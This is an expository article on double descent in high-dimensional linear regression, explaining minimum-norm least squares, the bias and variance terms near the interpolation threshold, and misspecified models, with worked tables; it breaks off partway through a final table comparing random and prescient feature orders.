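# Non-monotone test error in high-dimensional regression: when more parameters or more samples make predictions worse

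## Test error, exact fitting and the two curves

Test error, a fitted model's error on new data, is non-monotone when adding parameters or training samples sometimes raises it. Mathematicians can calculate such rises exactly in some cases of regression, the prediction of a number from measured quantities. The best-known form is double descent, in which test error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak where the model is just able to fit its training data exactly, and then falls again.

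The subject attracted wide attention in the late 2010s because neural networks large enough to reproduce every training example, including errors in the data, often predicted well on new data. Textbooks taught that such models would usually predict badly. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a single curve, double descent, that accommodates both the textbook view and the neural network results. Much of the theory concerns linear regression because it shows the same peak in test error and is far easier to analyse than a neural network.

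### Linear regression and its errors

Suppose that an estate agent wants to predict the prices of flats from their floor area, age, distance to a station and so on. Each flat with a known price is a sample, and each measured quantity is a feature. There are n samples and p features. In the version of the problem that Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, analyse, the response (here the price) of sample i is

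y_i = x_i·β + ε_i

where x_i is the list of the sample's p feature values, β is the list of p true coefficients, and ε_i is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Fitting the model means choosing a list of coefficients b to stand in for the unknown β, so a linear model has as many parameters as it has features.

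The training error of b is its average squared error on the n samples used for fitting. The test error is its expected squared error on a new sample from the same source. Even b = β has test error σ², because nobody can predict the noise in a new response. The excess risk is the test error minus σ², which equals the expected value of (x·b − x·β)² for a new x. Belkin and colleagues use "risk" to mean the test error, while Hastie and colleagues use it to mean the excess risk. The two differ only by the constant σ², so their curves peak in the same places.

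In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and unit variance, and the excess risk equals the squared distance between b and β. Predicting zero for every sample then has an excess risk of r², the squared length of β. This is the null risk, and a fitted model with a larger excess risk is worse than predicting zero. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is r²/σ².

### Many exact fits and the shortest one

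Most methods in machine learning start from empirical risk minimisation, which picks the model with the smallest average training loss from a class of candidates. For linear models with squared loss, this is ordinary least squares. It has a unique minimiser when p is at most n and no feature is a linear combination of the others. When p exceeds n, it has infinitely many minimisers, typically all with zero training error.

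For example, if a linear model has two parameters and its only training sample has features (1, 2) and response 5, any coefficients with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fit the sample exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). These three fits give different predictions for almost all other samples. For a new sample with features (1, 0), they predict 5, 3 and 1. Since they all fit the training data equally well, choosing between them requires a further rule.

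The usual rule is minimum-norm least squares, which takes the least-squares solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. The sums for the three fits above are 25, 10 and 5. The fit with sum 5, (1, 2), has the smallest sum of all the exact fits, and it is the only one that is a multiple of the sample's feature list.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure behind most neural network training, reaches the same answer if it starts from zero. Each step adds a multiple of the sample's features to b, in proportion to the current prediction error. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficients move from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and then (0.875, 1.75), halving the remaining error each time. Every point on this path is a multiple of (1, 2), so the path can only end at (1, 2). A different starting point can lead to a different answer. From (2, −1), which also predicts 0 for the training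 sample, the same procedure ends at (3, 1), because no step changes the part of b at right angles to (1, 2).

Hastie and colleagues give the general proof, which follows the same lines. Each step adds a combination of the training samples' feature lists, so the coefficients stay in the space that those lists span. Only one least-squares solution lies in that space. Any other solution differs from it by a component at right angles to all the training samples, which adds length without changing any training prediction. Gradient descent therefore reaches the shortest solution, provided the step size is small enough for it to converge. Bös and Opper (1997) derived the same end point in *Dynamics of Training* for a linear network trained from zero weights. The result depends on the model being linear in its parameters, and which solution gradient descent favours for neural networks in general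 remains an open problem.

Ridge regression provides a second way to reach the minimum-norm solution. It minimises the training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, so a larger ridge penalty λ shrinks the coefficients more strongly towards zero. In the example, λ = 5 gives (0.5, 1), which is also the point that gradient descent reached after one step. Stopping gradient descent early and adding a ridge penalty often have similar effects. As λ falls towards zero, the ridge solution approaches (1, 2), which is why statisticians also call minimum-norm least squares "ridgeless" regression.

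### Bias, variance and the interpolation threshold

The excess risk of a fitted model has two parts, bias and variance. If we refit the model many times with the same training features and fresh noise in the responses, bias is the error of the average fit, measured as a squared distance in the simplest case. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual fits from that average.

Both are easy to see with one sample. Suppose the true coefficients are (3, 1) and there is no noise. The response is again 5 and the minimum-norm fit is (1, 2), which misses the true coefficients by (2, −1). The bias is therefore 5, against a null risk of 10. The sample gives no information about the direction perpendicular to it, and the minimum-norm rule sets the coefficients' component in that direction to zero. When p is no larger than n and the model is correct, there is no such direction for least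 squares, so it has no bias and its excess risk is all variance.

Adding noise ε to the response shifts the fit by ε/5 times (1, 2), so the variance is σ²/5. If the sample's features had been (0.1, 0.2), in the same direction but a tenth as long, the bias would be the same but the variance would be 20σ², because fitting the noise with such small feature values takes very large coefficients. With more samples, the variance depends on the eigenvalues of the features' sample covariance matrix, each of which measures the spread of the training data along one direction. For uncorrelated features of unit variance, the variance of the fit is σ²/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues. One direction with hardly any spread can dominate the sum. Such directions are typical when p is close to n, where the peak can be calculated.

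The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model can first fit its training data exactly. In linear regression, this happens when the number of features p equals the number of samples n. Below the threshold, noisy data generally allow no exact fit. At the threshold there is exactly one, and its coefficients may be large. Above it there are many, and each remains available when a feature is added, because the new coefficient can be set to zero. The smallest coefficient norm among the exact fits therefore can't increase as features are added. Belkin and colleagues base their explanation of the second descent on this fact, but whether a smaller norm brings the fit closer to the truth depends on the problem.

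All of this assumes that the features include everything that matters for the response. A model is misspecified if none of its candidate functions is the true regression function. The estate agent's model would be misspecified if prices also depended on the view and nobody had recorded it. Adding a feature to a misspecified model adds a coefficient to estimate, but it can also supply missing information.

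### Two curves, both of them averages

There are two ways to cross the interpolation threshold. A model-size curve plots test error against the number of parameters, with the sample size fixed. A learning curve plots expected test error against the number of samples, with the model fixed. In terms of the parameter ratio γ = p/n they run in opposite directions. With 100 samples, raising p from 10 to 1,000 takes γ from 0.1 up to 10. With 100 features, raising n from 10 to 1,000 takes γ from 10 down to 0.1. Both paths pass γ = 1 on the way, and a peak there will show up on both curves. (Physics papers tend to plot the inverse ratio, n/p.)

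Names for these curves vary. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) call a plot of error against the number of features a "feature curve", and note that many researchers use "learning curve" to mean a plot of training progress against the number of optimisation steps. They add that a feature curve depends on the order in which features enter the model. When the features have no natural order, they recommend averaging over many random subsets of features.

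A curve is monotone if expected test error never rises along it, where the expectation is an average over all possible training sets of a given size. Error can still rise for a particular training set. For example, if someone estimates an unknown quantity by averaging noisy measurements and the first happens to be exactly right, the second will almost certainly make the estimate worse. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because the expected squared error over all possible pairs of measurements still falls from σ² to σ²/2, where σ² is the noise variance.

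Estimating that average in experiments takes some care. In *Generalization performance distributions along learning curves*, Turan, Loog and Tax (2026) trained a range of standard classifiers on ten datasets, with 1,000 repetitions at each training-set size. Earlier collections of learning curves had typically used 25. About 94% of the resulting performance distributions in the 2026 study failed a test for the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and some had two humps. The average is still well defined, but an estimate from a few runs may depend heavily on how many of them landed in the worse hump. A small bump in a measured learning curve is therefore weak evidence that the average itself is non-monotone, unless the curve averages many repetitions.

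The textbook model-size curve is U-shaped. A model that is too small misses real structure, and one that is too large also fits the noise, so the best size lies in between. Statistical learning theory appeared to support this, because its bounds on test error loosen as the capacity of the model class grows. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, a review, explains that these bounds cover the worst case over all data distributions and learning algorithms, so a very large model that predicts well does not contradict them. The usual expectation for the learning curve is that error falls as data is added. Viering and Loog find considerable evidence for well-behaved curves, often shaped like a power law or an exponential, but they also collect many exceptions. Other researchers have since studied formally when a learning curve must be monotone.

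Least squares is one of the exceptions. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (Krijthe and Loog, 2016) examined a classifier that runs a regression on class labels coded as numbers. When there were fewer samples than features, adding samples could raise its error rate. Krijthe and Loog simulated adding two samples and separated the effect into its components. Better estimates of the two class averages always helped. The harm came from the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gains new directions as samples are added. Near n = p, the spread along those directions is very hard to estimate. When they used the extra samples but kept the number of directions fixed, the error tended to fall, which suggests that the harm comes from how the fitting rule uses the new directions rather than from the extra data themselves.

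### From 1989 to the name "double descent"

Researchers described the peak some thirty years before it got its name. Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, studied classifiers trained by minimum-norm least squares, or the "pseudo-inverse solution". These could do very well on the training patterns and rather poorly on new ones, which they related to the spread of the covariance eigenvalues. In another paper that year, they plotted learning curves on artificial data that show double descent, as Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*. In 1990, Manfred Opper and colleagues used methods from statistical physics to prove that, for particular settings and in the limit of very many features, the pseudo-inverse solution improves as soon as n/p moves away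 from 1. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, found a phase transition at the same ratio in a linear model learning to imitate another. In pattern recognition, Skurichina and Duin (1999), in *Regularisation of Linear Classifiers by Adding Redundant Features*, describe an error that falls to a minimum as samples accumulate, rises to a maximum where the sample size equals the number of features, and then falls again. According to Loog and colleagues, Duin (2000), in *Classifiers in almost empty spaces*, was the first to show model-size curves of this kind on real data. In the same line of experiments, the linear support vector machine, which fits by a different criterion, had no peak.

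Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in a 2019 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They showed the curve in random-feature models, two-layer neural networks and ensembles of decision trees. They also suggested that earlier researchers might have overlooked it, because classical statistics usually works with a fixed set of features and because regularisation flattens the peak. In a 2020 letter to the same journal, Loog and colleagues disputed that the curve had been overlooked, citing work by Vallet, Opper, Duin and others. They contested only priority, and acknowledged that the 2019 findings go significantly beyond minimum-norm regression. The journal also printed a response, *REPLY TO LOOG ET AL* (2020), subtitled "Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon". The dates now seem largely undisputed. Belkin and Hsu cite the physics literature in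 *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), written with Ji Xu, and a later version of that paper refers readers to the letter. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks*, a study by a different group, similarly credits the physicists with observing double descent first and the later work with recognising its significance for modern machine learning.

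## A correctly specified linear model with independent features

The peak already appears in one of the simplest regression problems. The model includes every feature that matters, the features are independent of each other with mean zero and unit variance, and minimum-norm least squares fits all p coefficients to n samples. Hastie and colleagues prove that the excess risk then approaches

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and

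r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1,

where γ = p/n and r² is the null risk, as before. The term with r² is bias and the other two are variance. Both expressions grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

The result holds under proportional asymptotics, the limit in which n and p both grow while γ stays fixed. In a finite problem, the excess risk depends on which samples are in the training set. As n and p grow, this dependence fades, and almost every training set gives a value close to the formula. The classical limit lets n grow while p stays fixed. Liao and Mahoney (2025) compare the two limits in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*. In the classical limit, the excess risk is about σ²p/n, which falls steadily as n grows and has no peak. With 1,000 features, 1,100 samples and σ² = 0.01, the classical expression gives 0.009 and the proportional one gives 0.10.

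### Bias: the part of β outside the span of the data

When p exceeds n, the feature vectors of the n samples span only n of the p dimensions. Without noise, the minimum-norm fit is the projection of β onto that span, so it misses the component of β perpendicular to it. The bias is the squared length of that component.

For Gaussian features, Hastie and colleagues use a symmetry argument to find the average bias. Rotating all the samples together does not change their distribution, so the average depends only on the length of β, not its direction. We can therefore place β along any of the p coordinate axes and average over the choices. A projection onto an n-dimensional subspace keeps some share of the squared length of a unit vector along each axis, and these p shares add up to n, so the average share is n/p. The fit therefore keeps an average of n/p of β's squared length r² and misses the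 rest, which gives a bias of r²(1 − n/p), or r²(1 − 1/γ). With 1,000 features and 900 samples, it misses a tenth of β's squared length on average.

Noise adds a second error, which lies inside the span. The two errors are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the excess risk.

The split between bias and variance depends on what is averaged over. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, averages over the features as well as the noise. The average fit over all training sets is then (n/p)β, so the bias is only r²(1 − n/p)², and the remaining r²(n/p)(1 − n/p) counts as variance. The total is the same. Ridge regression with unlimited data and a penalty of γ − 1 would also shrink β by a factor of n/p, so minimum-norm least squares behaves, on average, as if it had this penalty. This "self-induced" penalty is zero at the interpolation threshold and grows as γ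 rises above 1. Bach (2023), in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*, develops this interpretation for more general features.

### Variance and the Marchenko–Pastur law

The variance is σ²/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero sample eigenvalues, so we need to know how those eigenvalues are distributed. Let X be the matrix of training features, with one row per sample. The variance also equals σ² times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (XᵀX)⁻¹ below the threshold and of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ above it. XᵀX has a row and a column for each feature, and XXᵀ holds the dot products between samples.

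When features are independent and have unit variance, all p eigenvalues of their true covariance matrix equal 1. If n is far larger than p, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix are all close to 1. If p is comparable to n, they remain spread out however large both numbers become, because among so many directions there are always some along which the samples vary very little and others along which they vary a lot. The Marchenko–Pastur law, proved in 1967, gives the exact shape of the spread. The nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = p/n. This interval runs from 0.47 to 1.73 at γ = 0.1, and from 0.003 to 3.80 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 1 the lower end is zero.

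The average eigenvalue stays at 1 throughout, but the average reciprocal does not, because eigenvalues near zero have enormous reciprocals. A compact form of the law gives its value. For γ below 1, let m(z) be the average of 1/(s − z) over all the eigenvalues s. Liao and Mahoney state the equation that m satisfies:

γzm² − (1 − γ − z)m + 1 = 0

At z = 0, m is the average reciprocal of the eigenvalues, and the equation reduces to (1 − γ)m = 1, which gives m = 1/(1 − γ). There are p eigenvalues, so the variance is (σ²/n) × p/(1 − γ) = σ²γ/(1 − γ).

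Above the threshold, p − n of the eigenvalues are zero, and the minimum-norm fit has no component in those directions. The rest are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ, in which samples and features swap roles. The same calculation therefore applies with n/p in place of p/n, and the variance is σ²/(γ − 1), which falls as γ increases. With many more features than samples, the samples are nearly orthogonal to each other, so XXᵀ is as easy to invert as XᵀX is with many more samples than features.

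Numerical analysts measure the same difficulty with the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. (The singular values of X are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XXᵀ.) When the condition number is large, small errors in the responses can cause large errors in the coefficients. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019) point out in *Double descent in the condition number* that the condition number of a random matrix peaks at n = p, the only case in which X has an ordinary inverse. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the condition number for 1,000 features is about 6 with 500 samples, 38 with 900 and 400 with 990.

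The peak disappears if we test the model on its own training inputs. Liao and Mahoney calculate that, for n above p, the average squared gap between the fitted values and the noise-free responses at those inputs is σ²p/n. If the training samples hardly vary along some direction, an error in the coefficient for that direction hardly changes the predictions for them. New samples vary along that direction as much as along any other, so the same error changes their predictions much more.

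### What one extra sample does

Adding a sample can make a fit worse, even in a small example. Suppose there are two features with true coefficients (3, 1), and the first sample has features (1, 0). The fit gets the first coefficient right apart from noise and sets the second to zero, so the bias is 1 and the variance is σ². Adding a second sample with features (1, 0.1), almost the same as the first, reduces the bias to zero. But the second coefficient is now the difference between the two responses divided by 0.1, which magnifies the noise in that difference tenfold. The variance rises from σ² to 201σ², so the second sample makes the fit worse if σ² is above 0.005.

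Nakkiran derives the exact effect of a new sample while n is below p. Let T be the trace of the inverse of XXᵀ, so that the variance from noise is σ²T. The new sample changes the trace to

T + (1 + a)/d

The term d is the squared length of the part of the new sample that lies outside the span of the earlier ones. The rest of the new sample is a combination of the earlier samples, and a is the sum of the squared weights in that combination. In the example, T = 1, a = 1 and d = 0.01, which gives 201. The increase is large when the new sample is nearly redundant, because d is then small.

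For random samples, Nakkiran replaces a and d with typical values. A sample has a squared length of about p, spread evenly over p directions, of which p − n are still free. So d averages p − n, and a averages T. Each new sample therefore raises the trace by about (1 + T)/(p − n). The increases grow as n approaches p because fewer free directions remain and T itself is larger. Treating n/p as continuous, Nakkiran turns this into a differential equation with the solution T = n/(p − n), which agrees with the Marchenko–Pastur law. Multiplying the steps directly gives T = n/(p − n + 1), because each sample multiplies 1 + T by (p − n + 1)/(p − n) and almost all the factors cancel.

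Just before the threshold, a new sample is almost certain to be nearly redundant. Nakkiran illustrates this with a simplified training set. In a version where every sample has the typical length √p, the first p − 1 samples lie along different coordinate axes, so all the singular values of X are √p, or about 32 for 1,000 features. The next random sample also has a length of about √p, but all except one of its coordinates lie in the span of the earlier samples. The remaining coordinate, g, has a typical size of 1. The samples can be combined so that everything within the earlier span cancels. This takes weights with a total squared length of about 2p and leaves a vector of length √p|g|. The smallest singular value can't exceed the ratio of the two lengths, |g|/√2, so adding one sample typically reduces it from about 32 to 0.7 or less. In real data the earlier samples are not at right angles,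 and the smallest singular value is even lower.

### The turning point and a problem with 1,000 features

The rule for one extra sample also shows where the learning curve turns upwards. Each new sample reduces the bias by r²/p. It raises the variance by σ²(1 + T)/(p − n), which equals σ²p/(p − n)² because 1 + T is about p/(p − n). The two cancel when (p − n)² = p²σ²/r², that is, at

n = p(1 − σ/r)

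An extra sample lowers the excess risk on average before this point and raises it from there up to n = p. The excess risk at the turning point is 2rσ − σ². The harmful range is a fraction σ/r of the interval from n = 0 to n = p, so it is short when there is little noise. It is 1% of the interval at an SNR of 10,000 and half of it at an SNR of 4.

Nakkiran's main example has 1,000 features, r = 1 and σ = 0.1, so the SNR is 100 and the null risk is 1. In simulations with 50 training sets for each sample size, the average test error closely followed the theory. The table gives the values from the limiting formula, and the last column gives the exact expected values for Gaussian features.

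| Samples n | Bias | Variance | Excess risk (limit) | Excess risk (exact, Gaussian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

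The expected excess risk starts to rise at 900 samples, where one more sample removes 0.001 of bias and adds 0.001 of variance. At 990 samples, one more removes the same amount of bias but adds about 0.1 of variance. Between 990 and 1,010 samples, the expected excess risk is above the null risk, so predicting zero would do better on average, although the fit from a particular training set may still do better than predicting zero. Someone who starts with 900 samples needs about 1,053 to bring the expected excess risk below its original value of 0.19.

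Someone with 990 samples could cut the excess risk from 1.00 to 0.19 by discarding 90 of them at random. The additional samples contain information about β, but they increase the risk because the fitting rule reproduces their noise exactly. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the peak without discarding any samples. Fitting the noise also makes the coefficients too large. By a formula from Hastie and colleagues, the expected squared length of the fitted coefficients is 0.99 at 900 samples and 1.98 at 990, while the true coefficients have squared length 1.

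All the harm in this problem comes from noise. If σ = 0, the excess risk falls in a straight line from r² at n = 0 to zero at n = p and stays there. With more noise, the risk starts rising at a smaller n, and once σ reaches r, even the first samples make predictions worse. The first sample has a squared length of about p, so on average it recovers r²/p of the signal and adds about σ²/p of noise, a net loss if the noise is stronger than the signal. If the two are equally strong, the loss starts out tiny and then grows. With 1,000 features and r = σ = 1, the excess risk is 1 with no data, 1.01 with 100 samples and 1.5 with 500. It does not return to 1 until there are 2,000 samples, so predicting zero gives a lower risk than fitting the model to fewer samples than that.

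### Exact values next to the threshold

For Gaussian features there is no need to take a limit. *Two models of double descent for weak features* gives the expected risk for every n and p. When the model fits all the relevant features, the excess risk is

σ²p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2,

infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1, and

r²(1 − n/p) + σ²n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2.

Leo Breiman and David Freedman had already derived the part for p up to n in 1983.

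The proof for p ≥ n uses the distance of each sample from the span of the others, because the diagonal entries of the inverse of XXᵀ are the reciprocals of these squared distances. There are p − n + 1 directions orthogonal to the span of the other n − 1 samples, so each squared distance is a sum of p − n + 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. The average reciprocal of such a sum is 1/(p − n − 1), and adding up n of them gives the variance term. At p = n and p = n + 1, the sum has only one or two terms, and values near zero are so common that the average reciprocal is infinite. The same reasoning with samples and features swapped shows that the variance term is also infinite at p = n − 1.

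The exact formula differs from the limit only by the −1 in the denominators, which hardly matters unless n is within a few samples of p. With 998 samples in the 1,000-feature problem, the limiting formula gives 5.0 and the exact formula gives 10.0.

At n = p the expected risk is infinite, but every training set gives a finite excess risk, typically some tens of times the null risk in this problem. The expectation is infinite because a few training sets have nearly singular design matrices. The average risk in a simulation at exactly n = p therefore never stabilizes. It depends on the worst training set so far, so readers can infer little about the true curve from the height of the peak in a published plot.

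### How much the peak depends on the assumptions

The limiting formula of Hastie and colleagues holds when the features are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero, unit variance and not too many extreme values (a finite moment of slightly more than fourth order). Features that take only the values 1 and −1 therefore give the same limiting risk as Gaussian features. Their expected risk at n = p is finite because there are only finitely many possible tables X, but the peak remains.

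*On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression* (Holzmüller, 2020) proves a more general result, a lower bound on the error that noise causes in minimum-norm regression. The bound holds for finite n and p and for a broad class of feature distributions. The main condition is that X almost surely has full rank, meaning that its rank is as large as its dimensions allow. Polynomial kernels and the outputs of random deep networks with smooth activation functions satisfy the assumptions. For all of these, noisy responses make minimum-norm regression perform badly near the threshold, so choosing different features from this class can't remove the peak.

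Choosing samples so that none is nearly redundant can prevent the peak in test error. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (Xu, Shen and Zhao, 2026) studies a case where this happens. The features are waves of D different frequencies, and each sample records the values of the waves at one of D positions. No position appears twice in a training set, so the samples are not independent draws. When the model fits all D waves, the samples are exactly at right angles to each other, and each is as informative as the first. If the null risk is 1 and σ² is the strength of the noise relative to the signal, the excess risk is 1 − (1 − σ²)n/D. It changes linearly with n, falling if the noise is weaker than the signal and rising if it is stronger, with no peak even at n = D. If the model uses only a random subset of p waves, the samples are no longer at right angles, and the risk again becomes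 infinite at p = n.

With independent features, test error has only one peak because the smallest nonzero eigenvalue reaches zero at only one ratio of p to n. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) finds that a single fitting rule can produce several peaks when the feature matrix can lose rank in several places.

### Why the formula is a poor guide to adding parameters

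So far p has stayed fixed while n varied. The formula depends only on γ, r² and σ², so it can also be plotted with n fixed and p growing, and the result looks like a model-size curve. Hastie and colleagues plot it this way and work out how its shape depends on the SNR.

Below the threshold, the fit beats the null risk if γ is less than SNR/(SNR + 1). Above it, there are two cases. If the SNR is at most 1, the excess risk is always worse than the null risk and falls towards it as γ grows. If the SNR is greater than 1, the fit beats the null risk once γ exceeds SNR/(SNR − 1), and the excess risk has a local minimum at

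γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1)

After the minimum, the risk rises towards the null risk from below. The minimum is the same turning point as n = p(1 − σ/r), written in terms of γ.

For example, let σ² = 1 and r² = 5. The excess risk is below the null risk of 5 when γ is below 0.83 or above 1.25. The local minimum is at γ = 1.81, where the excess risk is 3.47, higher than at any γ below 0.78. From there to γ = 10, the excess risk rises to 4.61, although the expected squared norm of the fit falls from 4.0 to 0.6. Past the local minimum, a smaller norm takes the fit further from the truth because most of the shrinkage falls on the signal.

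The excess risk reaches its minimum of zero at γ = 0, because the regression problem gets easier as p falls with r² held fixed. At p = 10 the whole signal sits in ten features, and at p = 1,000 a signal of the same total strength is spread over a thousand. The model includes every relevant feature in both cases, so moving along the curve changes the regression problem itself. The curve therefore does not show that an analyst should use as few features as possible regardless of the data. When an analyst drops features from a real model, the signal in those features is still in the responses, but the model can no longer account for it.

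Bach makes this objection to most of the linear-regression analysis by Hastie and colleagues, and adds that varying the problem in this way does not produce a double descent curve. The excess risk starts at zero and rises until the threshold, so there is no first descent. The objection does not apply to the learning curve, because p and β stay fixed as samples are added. A genuine model-size curve must also keep the full set of relevant features fixed and have the smaller models omit some of them.

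## A linear model with relevant features left out

Hastie and colleagues obtain a genuine model-size curve by splitting the relevant features into those that the analyst records, x, and those that nobody records, w. The response is

y = x·β + w·θ + ε

and the analyst fits minimum-norm least squares to x alone. All the features are independent, with mean zero and unit variance. The total signal strength r² is the squared length of β plus the squared length of θ, and κ is the fraction of it that lies in the recorded features. Adding a parameter now means recording one more feature, which moves that feature's signal from w·θ to x·β and raises κ. In the estate agent's problem, the view from a flat belongs to w until somebody notes it down.

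### Unseen signal acts as noise

Nothing in x helps to predict w·θ. To the fitting rule it looks exactly like extra noise, with mean zero and variance r²(1 − κ). The regression of y on x is therefore a correctly specified problem with signal strength r²κ and noise variance σ² + r²(1 − κ), and we can put these two values into the formulas for independent features. The prediction for a new sample also lacks that sample's own w·θ, which adds another r²(1 − κ). The excess risk approaches

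r²(1 − κ) + [r²(1 − κ) + σ²] × γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below 1, and

r²(1 − κ) + r²κ(1 − 1/γ) + [r²(1 − κ) + σ²]/(γ − 1) when γ is above 1.

Hastie and colleagues distinguish four parts. The first term is the misspecification bias, which no choice of coefficients for x can remove. The term with κ(1 − 1/γ) is the ordinary bias, the part of the recorded signal outside the span of the samples. The bracket contains the misspecification variance, which arises because the coefficients fit the signal from unrecorded features in the training responses, and the noise variance, which arises because they fit ε. The formula depends on the unrecorded features only through their combined signal, so their number doesn't matter and can even be infinite.

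If the unrecorded features are correlated with the recorded ones, the fit can recover some of their signal. For example, if flats near the station rarely have a view, the coefficient for distance to the station picks up part of the value of the view. Hastie and colleagues show that, for Gaussian features, only the part of that signal that cannot be predicted from x acts as noise.

### A worked curve

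The shape of the curve depends on how quickly the recorded features take up the signal. Hastie and colleagues use the example

1 − κ = (1 + γ)^(−a)

where a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. With r² = 5, σ² = 1 and a = 1, the unseen signal is 5/(1 + γ), and the four parts are as follows.

| γ | Misspecification bias | Bias | Misspecification variance | Noise variance | Excess risk |
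|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.00 | 7.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 | 0 | 23.68 | 9.00 | 35.32 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| 5.3 | 0.79 | 3.41 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 4.62 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 4.71 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

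Past the threshold, the four parts add up to 5 − (4γ − 11)/(γ² − 1), which falls below the null risk of 5 once γ exceeds 2.75. The lowest excess risk on the whole curve is 4.62, only 8% below that of predicting zero, and occurs at γ ≈ 5.3, or about 1,060 features for 200 samples.

Adding parameters increases the risk on two stretches of this curve, for different reasons. Between γ = 0 and the threshold, adding features captures more of the signal, but estimating the extra coefficients raises the variance by more than it lowers the misspecification bias. By γ = 0.5 the bias has fallen by 1.67 and the variance has risen by 4.33. Most of that variance comes from features the model still omits. Even if σ were zero, the risk would be infinite at γ = 1, whereas a correctly specified model has no peak without noise.

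Beyond γ = 5.3 the variance is small and still falling, but the risk rises because the fit captures less of the signal. Minimum-norm least squares captures on average a fraction 1/γ of the recorded signal, or r²κ/γ in total. In this example, that total is 2.50 at the threshold, 0.79 at γ = 5.3 and 0.45 at γ = 10. Each new feature adds a little signal but reduces the fraction that the fit captures from all the others.

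Hastie and colleagues remark that in a misspecified model the bias can also fall as γ grows past 1. The two bias terms add up to r²(1 − κ/γ), which falls only while κ grows faster than in proportion to γ. With their polynomial decay this never happens, because each new feature carries less signal than the average of those before it. The second descent in the table therefore comes entirely from variance. New information still accounts for part of the fall in variance, since each recorded feature removes some unseen signal from the noise.

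### When the lowest risk lies past the threshold

Near γ = 0, increasing γ by a small amount δ reduces the unseen signal by about ar²δ and adds about (r² + σ²)δ of variance. The risk therefore falls at first only if a is greater than 1 + 1/SNR. Otherwise it stays above the null risk all the way to the threshold. In the worked example, 1 + 1/SNR is 1.2, so with a = 1 the curve has no first descent, and the model with no features has the lowest risk below the threshold.

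Past the threshold, if the SNR is above 1, the risk eventually falls below the null risk for any positive a, because κ approaches 1 and the problem becomes more like the correctly specified one. Together these facts imply that the global minimum lies past the threshold when the SNR is above 1 and a is at most 1 + 1/SNR. It can also lie there for somewhat larger a, as the formula shows for r² = 5 and σ² = 1.

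| a | Lowest excess risk below the threshold | Lowest excess risk above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 (γ = 0) | 4.62 (γ ≈ 5.3) |
| 2 | 4.59 (γ ≈ 0.2) | 4.09 (γ ≈ 2.8) |
| 3 | 3.66 (γ ≈ 0.3) | 3.76 (γ ≈ 2.2) |
| 5 | 2.22 (γ ≈ 0.4) | 3.52 (γ ≈ 1.9) |

When a = 2, the test error curve shows a complete double descent, and its second minimum is lower than its first. When a = 3, the small model is slightly better than the large one. When a = 5, a model with 0.4 features per sample captures over 80% of the signal, leaving little for larger models to add.

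If the SNR is at most 1, the fit past the threshold never beats predicting zero. This holds even for the correctly specified model, and any signal in the unobserved features makes the fit worse. The risk then falls steadily as γ grows, but this second descent only approaches the null risk from above.

### Weak features and the order in which they enter

The exponent a describes features ordered from most to least useful. In *Two models of double descent for weak features*, Belkin, Hsu and Ji Xu compare such an order with a random one. Their first model has D independent Gaussian features, all relevant, of which the analyst uses p. Treating the signal in the omitted features as noise again gives the exact expected risk for every n and p. In a random order, the chosen features hold on average a fraction p/D of the signal. In the order that the paper calls "prescient", the analyst knows in advance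 which coefficients are largest and adds those features first.

Their example has D = 100, n = 40, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. For the prescient order, the squared coefficients are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so the first feature alone holds 61% of the signal. The formula gives these expected excess risks:

| Features p | Random order | Prescient order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
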